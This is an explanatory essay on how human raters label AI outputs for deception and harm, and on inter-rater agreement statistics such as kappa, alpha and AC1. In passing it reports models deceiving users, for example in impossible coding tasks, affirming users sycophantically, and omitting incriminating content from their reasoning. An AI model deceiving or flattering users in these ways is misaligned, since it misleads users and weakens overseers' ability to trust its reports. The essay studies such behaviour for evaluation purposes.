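# What Alignment Papers Should Disclose About Their Human Raters

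## How human judgments support claims about safety and honesty

Companies and researchers who build language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, publish claims about how those models behave, such as that a model refuses dangerous requests or rarely misleads its users. These claims make up much of the output of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. No instrument directly measures harm or dishonesty in a text, so at some point a person has to read what a model wrote and judge whether it is harmful or dishonest. The quality of the published figure depends on the quality of that judgment.

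A rater, also called an annotator, labeler or coder, is a person who reads a model's output and assigns it a label or score. An item is one thing a rater judges, such as a response, a conversation or a pair of responses. The rubric is the set of written instructions for assigning labels.

### Four uses of human judgment

The simplest way to use human judgments is to have people label a model's outputs and then count the labels. For *DECOR* (2026), a method for auditing deception by language models, two specialists independently labelled each of 600 scenarios generated by the model DeepSeek-R1.

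Labelling everything by hand takes time and money, so many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that labels another model's outputs, for most of the work and ask people to label only a sample. The human labels serve as reference labels (often called gold labels), the final labels that the researchers treat as correct and use to check the judge. Sample sizes vary considerably. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, eighteen bilingual raters labelled 3,000 outputs, 5% of the total. In *Four Bridges* (2026), which measures deception among AI agents in a game, three raters labelled 24 of 392 runs. The deception rate in a paper of this kind is calculated from the judge's labels, and the human labels are the evidence that those labels are accurate.

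Raters also compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Large collections of these choices, called preference data, are used to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people prefer. Developers also use comparisons to evaluate models. For the GPT-5 system card, the safety report released with the model in August 2025, OpenAI asked 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement to try to get help with violent attacks from two models whose names it hid. They judged the new model safer in 65% of comparisons. However, preferences can also reflect qualities that nobody asked for. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), an analysis of three public preference datasets, found that preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average than rejected ones, although ties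 were common and the largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate.

Finally, people supply a human baseline, a measure of how humans do on the same task. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did. For general advice questions, the human answers came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. Cheng and colleagues note that these answers probably reflect prevailing American norms. Friends of the person asking might well have been more indulgent, which would have made the gap smaller.

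### From 1,000 transcripts to 4%

Suppose a laboratory announces that its assistant deceived the user in 4% of 1,000 transcripts. Real claims are similar. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 system card that an automated monitor had flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from its earlier model o3 and about 2.1% from the reasoning version of GPT-5.

The invented laboratory gives 1,000 transcripts and a rubric to two raters. Working independently, each rater marks every transcript "deceptive" or "not deceptive". Each flags 40 as deceptive, including 30 that both flag and 10 that the other does not. A third rater reads the 20 disputed transcripts and decides that 10 are deceptive. The final count is 40 deceptive transcripts, or 4% of the total.

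Every step in this procedure involves a choice that the announcement leaves out.

What the 4% describes depends on how the laboratory picked the transcripts. A random sample from ordinary use would estimate the everyday rate. If staff instead picked conversations in which the assistant had failed at its task, the 4% describes behaviour after failure, and the everyday rate could be far lower. Published rates vary widely with this choice. The reasoning version of GPT-5 drew flags on 2.1% of responses in production-like conversations but had a deception rate of 17% on coding tasks that OpenAI had made impossible to complete. For o3 the corresponding figures were 4.8% and 47%. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) ran one model, Qwen3-32B, under the same neutral instruction on three sets of scenarios, and the same monitor flagged 0%, 27% and 47% of its responses. Some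 laboratories disclose how they selected their samples. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that staff chose the tasks in its coding-deception test to elicit dishonesty, and that the rates should not match those in production.

Results also depend on the raters' backgrounds. If an assistant says it has run a program's tests and the log shows that it has not, a programmer will catch the lie, but a rater who cannot read the log will probably miss it. A laboratory that hired raters who cannot read logs would therefore report a lower rate of lying for the same model. Background also affects judgments of what is appropriate. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025) used five PhD-level raters to judge what a model should do in situations that involve privacy. All five were based in the United States and affiliated with universities, and the paper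 warns that their sense of what is appropriate may not hold elsewhere.

What the laboratory told the raters may matter more than who they were, because published studies define deception differently. Suppose that in one of the thousand transcripts, a user asks whether a backup has finished, and the assistant says yes without checking when the backup has failed. Asad and colleagues told their human raters to judge the misleading impression a response leaves and not to infer intent, which would make this transcript deceptive. The raters for *DECOR* looked for falsification, concealment and equivocation, and they could read the model's recorded thoughts alongside its answer, so they might have found a deliberate bluff or only confusion. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) based one set of labels on the effect on the listener. A conversation with a dishonest agent counted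 as deceptive if the participant abandoned a correct answer or lost more than 20 percent of their confidence in it. Under a similar rule, a user who doubted the assistant and checked the backup would not count as deceived. Any of these rubrics could lead to the result "Deceived the user in 4% of transcripts", but each would count a different set of 40 transcripts.

Even when the definition is fixed, the way a question is asked can change the answer. *Discipline and Label* (2024), a study of how annotation sorts people into social categories, describes two ways to design a labelling task. A requester can ask for the rater's own opinion ("does this statement offend you?") or ask whether the text contains features from a checklist. A checklist leaves less room for personal judgment, but doesn't eliminate it. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compared five versions of a form for labelling hate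 speech and offensive language in tweets, and found that the form's design affected the models trained on the labels.

Raters' judgments may depend on whether they see the whole transcript or only the last reply, and whether they know which company's model they are reading. Raters may tire after hundreds of transcripts, and a second rater who can see the first one's label may go along with it. Some material is also harder to judge. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, raters decided whether texts broke a given safety rule. Their individual labels matched the dataset's labels 88.1% of the time for the original user requests and 72.6% for model responses.

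Two raters produce two labels per transcript, but the headline figure needs one. Aggregation is the rule that turns several labels for an item into a single label. With three raters, researchers can use the majority label, as *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) did with three experts to set its reference label. With numerical scores, they can take the mean. Two raters who disagree on a yes-or-no question have no majority, so the invented laboratory used adjudication, in which discussion or a further rater settles the disagreement. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deception in software work, also used adjudication, with two researchers labelling 100 responses and a third resolving their disagreements. The invented laboratory could instead have used the same raters' labels to report 3%, by counting only the transcripts that both raters flagged, or 5%, by counting every transcript that either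 rater flagged.

The laboratory still has choices to make when it writes up the result. If the rubric had allowed the answer "unclear", and raters had given it to 100 transcripts with no deception label, dropping them would change the rate from 40 out of 1,000 (4%) to 40 out of 900 (4.4%). When Asad and colleagues compared the monitor with human labels, they left out the items that their raters had marked unclear, and they disclosed this. The choice of unit matters even more. If each transcript contains ten responses and each deceptive transcript contains one lie, the same evidence supports a rate of 0.4% of responses. A single percentage also does not measure severity, because a false claim to have double-checked a sum counts the same as a concealed deletion of the user's files. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks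 and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on such pass-or-fail proportions.

### Reliability and validity

Labels are reliable to the extent that repeating the rating would produce the same labels, and valid to the extent that they measure what the claim is about. Suppose the rubric had told the two raters to flag every transcript in which the assistant says something false. Careful raters with access to a reference library would agree almost every time, and again a month later, so the labels would be highly reliable. But they would count every honest mistake as deception, and the 4% would measure how often transcripts contain errors rather than how often the assistant deceives. Agreement coefficients, which papers usually cite to show that their labels are sound, measure reliability and cannot detect this problem.

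### Following, reporting and adequacy

To decide whether to trust the 4%, a reader can ask of each step whether the laboratory followed a given practice, whether it reported doing so, and whether the practice was good enough for the claim. The answers can easily differ. The laboratory may have trained its raters for a week without reporting it, or it may truthfully report that it trained them when the training lasted only ten minutes.

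Most of the large-scale evidence covers only what papers report. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers on language generation and gave credit for any information about an item on their list, whether or not it was sufficient. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) scored each labelling task by the share of applicable details that the paper disclosed. Neither score measures the quality of the work, since a paper can leave excellent work undescribed or describe poor work in full. A report also doesn't guarantee that the practice took place. Mei and colleagues point out that authors fill in conference checklists themselves and that peer reviewers rarely audit the answers.

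Whether raters are adequate also depends on the claim. Five American academics may be adequate raters for a claim about privacy norms on American campuses, but they are not adequate for a claim about what users worldwide would accept, however fully the paper describes them. Readers can make that judgment only if the laboratory discloses who the raters were.

### Labels without an answer key

In some fields, people can catch raters' mistakes by checking the labels. A sum is right or wrong, for example, and a program passes or fails its tests. The GPT-5 system card reports that OpenAI compared an automated fact-checker with human raters and found that they agreed on 75% of factual claims. Staff then examined the disagreements and concluded that the fact-checker tended to catch more real errors than the raters did. They could reach that conclusion only because the claims could be checked against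 facts about the world.

Raters have no comparable way to settle whether a model was being deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. A rater who applies that label is claiming to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do, and both are hard to establish from a transcript. Smith and colleagues compare the problem to a dog that whines at the door as though it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may be manipulating its owner, or it may just as well have learned that whining opens doors. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe something false. Many test scenarios also ask the model to play a role,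 and it is unclear whether a model that lies in character intends to mislead anyone. Sometimes the prompt seems to change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere.

Reading the model's written reasoning helps, and Smith and colleagues considered labels based on it sound for the models of 2025. But the reasoning is becoming weaker evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Asad and colleagues, whose monitor read the reasoning, say that its agreement with other judges does not establish accuracy, because no ground-truth deception label exists for those responses.

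Safety labels pose a different difficulty because they are partly value judgments. Yu and colleagues call safety benchmarks normative rather than descriptive. The same chemistry explanation can help a student or a poisoner, and raters cannot look up how much risk to accept for the student's sake. Two raters who fully understand a response may still disagree about it without either making an error.

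Without an answer key, researchers can also easily measure a similar quality by mistake. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reworded human-written advice to sound more open to the other person's view while keeping its conclusions. The reworded advice scored higher on common measures of sycophancy, although it was no more deferential in substance. Human raters have the same problem. The two specialists who labelled each scenario for *DECOR* agreed closely in most domains but much less on responses about education, where they struggled to tell strategic vagueness from the ordinary simplification teachers use.

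## How agreement between raters is measured

An agreement coefficient, commonly kappa or alpha, compares how often raters gave the same label with how often they would have done so by chance. For a rare behaviour such as deception, different coefficients can give very different values for the same labels.

The invented laboratory's 1,000 transcripts show how this happens. Suppose each rater again flags 40 transcripts as deceptive, but the two now coincide on 20 of them instead of 30:

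| | Rater B: deceptive | Rater B: not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: deceptive | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Rater A: not deceptive | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

If a third rater upholds half of the 40 disputed flags, the laboratory still announces a deception rate of 4%.

### Agreement beyond chance

Observed agreement is the share of items on which the raters gave the same label. Here it is (20 + 940) / 1,000, or 0.96. It is high mainly because neither rater saw anything wrong in 940 of the transcripts. If each rater had flagged 40 transcripts at random, they would still have agreed on about 923. Even if they had never flagged the same transcript, their 80 flags would have left 920 transcripts on which they agreed. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, give a similar example. Two raters who each mark 15% of items as positive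 can disagree on at most 30% of the items, so their observed agreement cannot fall below 70%.

Agreement coefficients correct for this. Write O for observed agreement and E for the agreement expected by chance. The raters have beaten chance by O − E. The most they could have beaten it by is 1 − E, if they had agreed on every item. Dividing what they achieved by what was possible gives the general form:

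**coefficient = (O − E) / (1 − E)**

The result is 1 when the raters agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, writes the common coefficients in this form and explains that they differ mainly in how they define E. E cannot be observed directly. Menzner and Leidner (2026) stress in *Multi-Label Agreement* that it follows from a model of how labels would fall if the raters agreed only by chance. Most disputes about coefficients concern that model.

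### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen published kappa in 1960, for two raters who sort the same items into unordered categories. Cohen's model keeps each rater's own habits and assumes that the two choose independently. If rater A puts a share a₁ of items in the first category and rater B puts b₁ there, they coincide on that category by chance with probability a₁ × b₁. Adding up the categories gives

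**E = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …**

For the 1,000 transcripts, E is 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96, or 0.9232. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or 0.48, which means the raters achieved slightly less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance. When they both flagged 30 of the same transcripts, observed agreement was 0.98 and kappa was 0.74. Losing ten shared flags lowers observed agreement by only 0.02 but lowers kappa by 0.26.

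Agreement on a single class is a simpler measure that shows the weakness clearly. It is twice the number of items both raters put in the class, divided by the total number of times the two raters used it. For "deceptive" that is 2 × 20 / (40 + 40), or 0.50, so when one rater flagged a transcript, the other also flagged it only half the time. For "not deceptive" it is 0.98.

### More raters and missing labels

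With three or more raters, researchers usually turn to a coefficient that Joseph Fleiss proposed in 1971. It counts agreement in pairs. If two of three raters call a transcript deceptive and one does not, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so that transcript scores one third. O is the average of these scores. To get E, Fleiss pooled all the raters' labels, took the share p of labels in each category, and added the squares:

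**E = p₁² + p₂² + …**

Fleiss called the result kappa, which has caused confusion ever since because, as Klein explains, it extends Scott's pi to more raters, not Cohen's kappa. Scott's pi is the older coefficient and assumes that all raters share the same underlying rates. The two coefficients are equal on the worked table because both raters flag 40 transcripts. Now suppose rater A flags 60 and rater B flags 20, all of them among A's 60. Observed agreement is still 0.96 and Scott's pi is still 0.479, but Cohen's kappa rises slightly, to 0.485, although A now flags three times as many transcripts as B. The difference is small here, but a paper that reports "kappa" for three raters should still say which kappa it means. Conger did extend Cohen's kappa to more raters, but calculating that version requires knowing which rater gave each label, not just the counts.

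Fleiss' kappa in its original form also needs the same number of labels for every item, and large labelling projects rarely manage that. A common solution is Krippendorff's alpha, which Klaus Krippendorff developed for content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and broadcasts. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

**alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)**

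Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. This is the general form rearranged, since disagreement is one minus agreement. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the pool of all labels, without replacement, will differ. The two raters produced 2,000 labels, of which 80 are "deceptive", so expected disagreement is 2 × 80 × 1,920 / (2,000 × 1,999), or 0.0768. Observed disagreement is 0.04, so alpha is 1 − 0.04 / 0.0768, or 0.48.

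Alpha matches Cohen's kappa here only because the totals are equal. The formulas in Klein and in Menzner and Leidner show that alpha pools the raters' labels, so it matches Scott's pi, apart from a small correction that shrinks as the number of labels grows. These formulas contradict *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement statistics for language research, which describes alpha and kappa as mathematically equivalent for two raters with unordered categories and no missing labels.

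Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, proposed alpha as the standard measure because it works with any number of raters, with ordered or unordered categories, and with gaps in the data. Alpha ignores items that only one rater labelled and uses every available pair of labels on the rest. Klein cites evidence that using all the available labels gives less biased results than discarding every incomplete item, provided the gaps are random, but knew of no studies of other kinds of gap. This limits its use in safety work because, if raters skip the transcripts they find hardest, the remaining labels come from easier material and any coefficient calculated from them will overstate how well the raters agree.

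### Ordered categories and scores

Many rubrics ask how harmful a response is, perhaps on a scale from 1 to 4. Cohen's kappa treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 the same as one between 1 and 4. In 1968 Cohen introduced weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Linear weights reduce the credit in proportion to the distance, so on a four-point scale ratings one step apart get 0.67, two steps apart get 0.33 and three steps apart get 0. Quadratic weights give more credit for small gaps, with values of 0.89, 0.56 and 0. The same weights apply to both O and E, and the formula is otherwise unchanged. The choice of weights can change the result considerably, so a report of weighted kappa is incomplete unless it states which weights were used. Alpha handles ordered categories similarly, by assigning larger distances to larger disagreements.

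For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It measures how much of the variation in the scores comes from real differences between items:

**ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + error variance)**

Suppose rater A gives four responses harm scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and rater B gives the same responses 4, 6, 8 and 10. They rank the responses identically, and the ordinary correlation between their scores is 1, but B is consistently two points harsher. The formula above, which James lists as ICC(2,1), penalizes this difference and gives 0.77. ICC(3,1) leaves out rater variance and gives 1. If a laboratory announces that responses scoring 8 or more are dangerous, B's severity matters a great deal, and only ICC(2,1) reflects it. Other versions describe the average of several raters' scores, which is more reliable than a single score.

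The main choices look like this:

| Data | Suitable coefficients |
|---|---|
| Two raters, unordered categories, no gaps | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more raters, unordered categories, equal numbers of labels per item | Fleiss' kappa |
| Any number of raters, some labels missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Ordered categories | Weighted kappa for two raters; alpha with an ordinal distance; Gwet's AC2 |
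| Numerical scores | ICC; alpha with an interval distance |

### The prevalence effect

Kappa and alpha depend heavily on prevalence, the share of items that truly belong to a category. If two raters have an observed agreement of 0.96 and each flags half of the transcripts, kappa is 0.92. If each flags 4%, kappa is 0.48. If each flags 2%, kappa is just below zero, because the 4% of transcripts on which they disagree account for all their flags, and they never flag the same transcript. Statisticians call high observed agreement with low kappa the kappa paradox.

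Many researchers consider it a defect that kappa depends on how common the labeled behavior is. The complaint is partly fair, because kappa can differ between samples even when the raters are equally careful with both. Suppose two raters each mislabel a random 2% of whatever they read. They will agree on about 96% of any sample, but their kappa will be about 0.92 if half of the transcripts are deceptive and about 0.48 if 21 in 1,000 are. A coefficient that measured only carefulness would be the same for both samples.

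But the labels have become less useful. With 21 deceptive transcripts in 1,000, each of these raters correctly flags about 20 and wrongly flags about 20 of the remaining 979. About half of the flags are mistakes, and each rater would report a deception rate of 4% when the true rate is about 2%. These raters would produce almost exactly the table at the start of this section. A 2% error rate matters little when half of the transcripts are deceptive, but when deception is this rare, it produces about as many false flags as correct ones. The low kappa is useful to someone who wants to know whether a flag can be trusted.

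Readers should therefore not compare kappas from samples with very different prevalences. A laboratory that fills its validation sample with suspicious transcripts will usually get a higher kappa than one that samples at random, even if both use the same raters. Similarly, if nearly every response in a sample scores 1 out of 10 for harm, the responses vary so little that small differences between raters will lower the ICC.

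### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, a coefficient that resists the paradox. In *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, Gwet objects that Cohen's model does not describe what raters do. Two people who read the same transcripts do not label all of them independently, because they recognise the easy cases and agree about them for good reason. They might guess only on hard cases, so only those can produce agreement by chance.

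Gwet turns this idea into a formula in two steps. He first assumes that a rater who guesses among q categories chooses each with equal probability, so a guess produces agreement with probability 1/q. He then estimates the share of items that involve guessing from how evenly the labels spread across the categories. Pure guessing would spread them evenly, so the estimate is highest when the spread is even and low when nearly all labels fall in one category. For two categories, with a share p of labels in one of them, this estimate is 4p(1 − p).

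In the worked example p is 0.04, so the formula treats about 15% of the transcripts as guesses. Half of those guesses agree by chance, which makes E equal to 0.0768. AC1 is (0.96 − 0.0768) / (1 − 0.0768), or 0.96. For any number of categories the expected agreement is

**E = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + …] / (q − 1)**

AC2 is the weighted version for ordered categories and numerical scores.

The same 2,000 labels therefore have a kappa of 0.48 and an AC1 of 0.96. The two values differ only because E is 0.92 for kappa and 0.08 for AC1.

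### A remedy or a different quantity

Supporters of AC1 argue that kappa subtracts far too much for chance agreement. Gwet gives an example in which two clinicians sort 100 patients with back pain into three syndromes. They agree on 65% of the patients, but kappa is 0.32 and AC1 is 0.53. Gwet also reports simulations in which AC1 estimated the raters' true reliability well. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than kappa-type coefficients.

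Vach and Gerke reply that AC1 is a different quantity from kappa and cannot replace it. For two categories, Gwet's E is 2p(1 − p), the probability that two independent raters with the same rates would *disagree*. Vach and Gerke find it counterintuitive to measure agreement against expected disagreement. They show that, as a result, AC1 rises while kappa falls if one category becomes rarer and observed agreement stays fixed. AC1 can also be high when the raters' labels are unrelated. In one of their examples, each rater marks 90% of items as positive and the two agree as little as those rates allow, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76. They also criticize Gwet's simulations for defining the "true" reliability within Gwet's own framework, which gave AC1 an obvious advantage.

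The objection is especially serious for rare behaviours. These are the values for two raters who each flag 40 of 1,000 transcripts, depending on how many flags they share:

| Transcripts both flag | Observed agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on "deceptive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | −0.04 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 2 (roughly chance) | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
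| 30 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two raters who never agree that a transcript is deceptive still get an AC1 of 0.91. The coefficient is therefore stable partly because it can only vary between 0.91 and 1 here.

AC1 also depends on categories that nobody uses. Menzner and Leidner illustrate this with three raters who labelled four sentences for 31 types of media bias. Across all 31 types, AC1 averaged over the labels was 0.90, and a Fleiss-type coefficient was 0.23. Removing the 20 types that no rater had used lowered AC1 to 0.65 and left the Fleiss-type coefficient unchanged. A safety rubric with many rarely used harm categories could get a high AC1 for the same reason.

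Gwet's defence is that raters who put everything in one category must know what they are doing. That may be true of clinicians, but it is much less convincing for a tired rater who has learned that "not deceptive" is nearly always right and clicks it without reading. Gwet also argues that choosing a category because it seems more likely to be correct is not random, but a rater can make that choice from the base rate alone, without using the transcript.

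In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to summarise Reddit posts about harms from AI. Two researchers judged whether each of 100 summaries was factual. They agreed on 92%, with a kappa of 0.292 and an AC1 of 0.910. Rowe and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the prevalence effect and conclude that AC1 and observed agreement show consistently strong reliability.

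The published figures fit only one possible table. Both researchers marked the same two summaries as unfactual, and only one of them marked each of another eight that way. Agreement on the "unfactual" class was therefore 0.33. The researchers clearly agreed that most summaries were factual, which may be enough for a claim about the typical summary. But they mostly disagreed about which summaries were unfactual, and this matters in a safety evaluation because its purpose is usually to study failures.

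Kappa was exactly zero in three rows of the same study, including one where the researchers agreed on 86% of 14 items. Rowe and colleagues explain that kappa reaches zero where one researcher gave every item the same label. O and E are then equal whatever labels the other researcher gives. Rowe and colleagues are right that such a zero doesn't prove the researchers were careless. The AC1 of 0.835 for those 14 items doesn't prove they were careful, though, because labels that never vary contain no evidence that the researcher who gave them can tell the categories apart.

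On balance, Gwet is right that Cohen's model poorly describes how people label things. But zero on Cohen's kappa has a clear, useful meaning, which is that knowing one rater's label doesn't help predict the other's. Zero on AC1 has no such meaning, so AC1 is a poor choice as the only coefficient behind a claim about something rare. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results and reporting others to show how much the result depends on the model. Choosing in advance also prevents researchers from calculating several coefficients and publishing the highest.

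### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers often translate a coefficient into words, and most of the words come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. Each of their labels applies from a minimum kappa up to the minimum for the next label:

| Label | Minimum kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 0.81 |
| Substantial | 0.61 |
| Moderate | 0.41 |
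| Fair | 0.21 |
| Slight | 0 |
| Poor | none (any negative value) |

Landis and Koch chose these bands to have consistent names while discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four degrees of certainty about multiple sclerosis. They did not derive the bands from data or theory, and they called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" but useful as benchmarks for that example. The neurologists agreed on 43% of patients in Winnipeg and 48% in New Orleans, giving kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. This example does not show how much agreement is enough for a claim about AI deception.

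Researchers also apply the bands to coefficients they were not meant for. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), a study of personality disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-authored, applied them to AC1, and Vach and Gerke note that many others followed. Because AC1 is nearly always higher than kappa, the same ratings can get a better label. The two raters of the 1,000 transcripts have "moderate" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. Vach and Gerke say that nobody should use the bands for AC1, and they regard pressure on researchers to switch coefficients and keep the labels as an attempt at whitewashing.

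Krippendorff set a stricter standard for alpha. His textbook *Content Analysis* advises researchers to rely on variables with an alpha of at least 0.8, and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.8. He also treated these numbers as conventions, and argued that the right standard depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do. In the example of the 1,000 transcripts, the raters would have to agree on at least 28 of their 40 flags to reach 0.667, and on at least 33 to reach 0.8. They agreed on 20, which Landis and Koch would call "moderate" agreement but which is too low for even a tentative conclusion by Krippendorff's standard.

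The consequences of error are a better guide to how much agreement is needed than either scale. A developer roughly comparing two prototypes can tolerate noisy labels, especially if the noise affects both equally. A laboratory that uses a 4% deception rate to justify a release needs more reliable labels. An agreement threshold is useless without the name of the statistic it applies to.

*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) gives an unusually candid account of an ambiguous agreement threshold. The study used four LLM judges to mark each of 15 kinds of information as absent, partial or present in disaster situation reports. The project plan, written before labelling began, required agreement of at least 0.7 with a human on 100 hand-scored items but did not specify which measure of agreement to use. The scoring code, also written beforehand, used observed agreement, while some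 of the notes referred to Cohen's kappa.

The plan didn't say which measure of agreement had to reach 0.7, and the number of judges that passed depends on which of three defensible measures is used. Observed agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.91, so all four judges passed. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, and only the judge built on Gemini passed. Kumar also calculated kappa with linear weights, a reasonable choice because the three labels have an order. By that measure the judge built on Qwen would have passed too, with 0.715. Kumar disclosed the ambiguity and reported all the figures. If the paper had said only that its judges met a pre-planned agreement threshold of 0.7, the statement would have been true, but readers couldn't have discovered the problem.

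### What to report together

No single statistic is enough, but a small set covers most of what a reader needs and fits in a few lines. The first is a coefficient that suits the data. Researchers should name it in full, as in "Krippendorff's alpha with an ordinal distance was 0.8", because "agreement was 0.8" could refer to several different measures. They should calculate it from the raters' independent labels, before any discussion or adjudication, as Rowe and colleagues did, because raters will naturally agree once they have settled their differences.

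Papers should report observed agreement beside the coefficient, because the two together reveal the prevalence effect. When kappa is 0.48 and observed agreement is 0.96, the raters disagree about a few rare cases. When kappa is the same but observed agreement is 0.74, the raters use two categories equally often and disagree on about a quarter of the items. These two problems probably have different remedies.

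Agreement on each class matters most when a paper's claim concerns a rare class. For the 1,000 transcripts, the 0.50 for "deceptive" is easier to interpret than any coefficient and harder to dismiss. It isn't corrected for chance, but two raters who each flagged 4% of items at random would score only 0.04. The correction matters more for a common class, and readers should rely less on this figure alone in that case.

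Coefficients also need a confidence interval, the range of values that are reasonably compatible with the data. The variance formula that Klein takes from Gwet gives a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.62 for the worked kappa. That is wide for a sample of 1,000 because only 60 transcripts were flagged by any rater. On Landis and Koch's scale, the interval runs from "fair" to "substantial". Gwet has proposed choosing the highest band that the true value reaches or exceeds with at least 95% probability. The probability that the true kappa is above 0.41 is only about 84%, so by that rule agreement is "fair" rather than "moderate".

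This interval covers only the uncertainty about how much the same two raters would agree on a different sample of transcripts. A different pair of raters might agree more or less. Klein describes a method that includes this second uncertainty by recalculating the coefficient with each rater left out in turn, but it needs at least three raters. Gwet warns in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that the variance formula several statistical packages supply for Fleiss' kappa is invalid for confidence intervals, so researchers should state how they obtained their intervals.

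The full table, which counts the items that received each combination of labels, is the most useful item to disclose and takes the least effort to report. For two raters and two categories, it has four numbers, such as 20, 20, 20 and 940. From these a reader can calculate every coefficient for unordered categories in this section, check the confidence interval, and see whether one rater flagged far more often than the other. Readers would not have to reconstruct how many failures both raters had seen, as they do with the Reddit summaries. With more categories the table is larger but still fits in an appendix, and it shows which labels the raters confuse. When there are many raters and some labels are missing, one table can't hold everything, and the equivalent is to release each rater's label for each item, with a stable anonymous identifier for every rater. Readers can also use these labels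 to investigate why the raters disagreed, which they can't learn from a coefficient.

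## What disagreement between raters means

Suppose two raters are given a transcript in which the assistant assures a user, without checking, that a backup has finished. One labels it deceptive and the other does not. One rater may have clicked without reading. The rubric may not specify whether a careless assurance counts as deception. The transcript may omit the log that shows the assistant never checked. Or both raters may have seen everything, understood the rubric the same way, and still disagreed about whether a confident guess wrongs the user.

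Each of these adds one disagreement to the table of labels and lowers kappa by the same amount, but they call for different remedies:

| Source of disagreement | Typical signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Raters change their answers when an item returns, work very fast, or give every item the same label | Better training, pay or selection |
| Unclear rubric | Raters are consistent, but their disputes cluster on one kind of case | Rewrite the rubric and label again |
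| Ambiguous item | Many raters split on the same item and mention missing facts | Supply the context, or allow the answer "unclear" |
| Difference in values | Raters cite the same facts and the same rule but weigh them differently | Report the split and decide whose judgment counts |

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, similarly sorts the causes into those in the data, the task and the rater. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes mistakes, ambiguous policies and differing values. It adds that ambiguity and values often overlap, because a developer can rarely clarify a safety policy without taking a side. If the laboratory amends its rubric to count careless assurances as deception, its raters will probably agree more, but only because it has settled a question of values for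 them.

### Asking the same question twice

A simple test for carelessness is to show raters some items again without telling them. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Raters who are this inconsistent will also disagree with each other, even if they share the same values.

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such contradictions in two public datasets. Raters scored model responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms, both on scales up to 100. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange, a greeting and a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. One PluriHarms rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request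 for much the same thing. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

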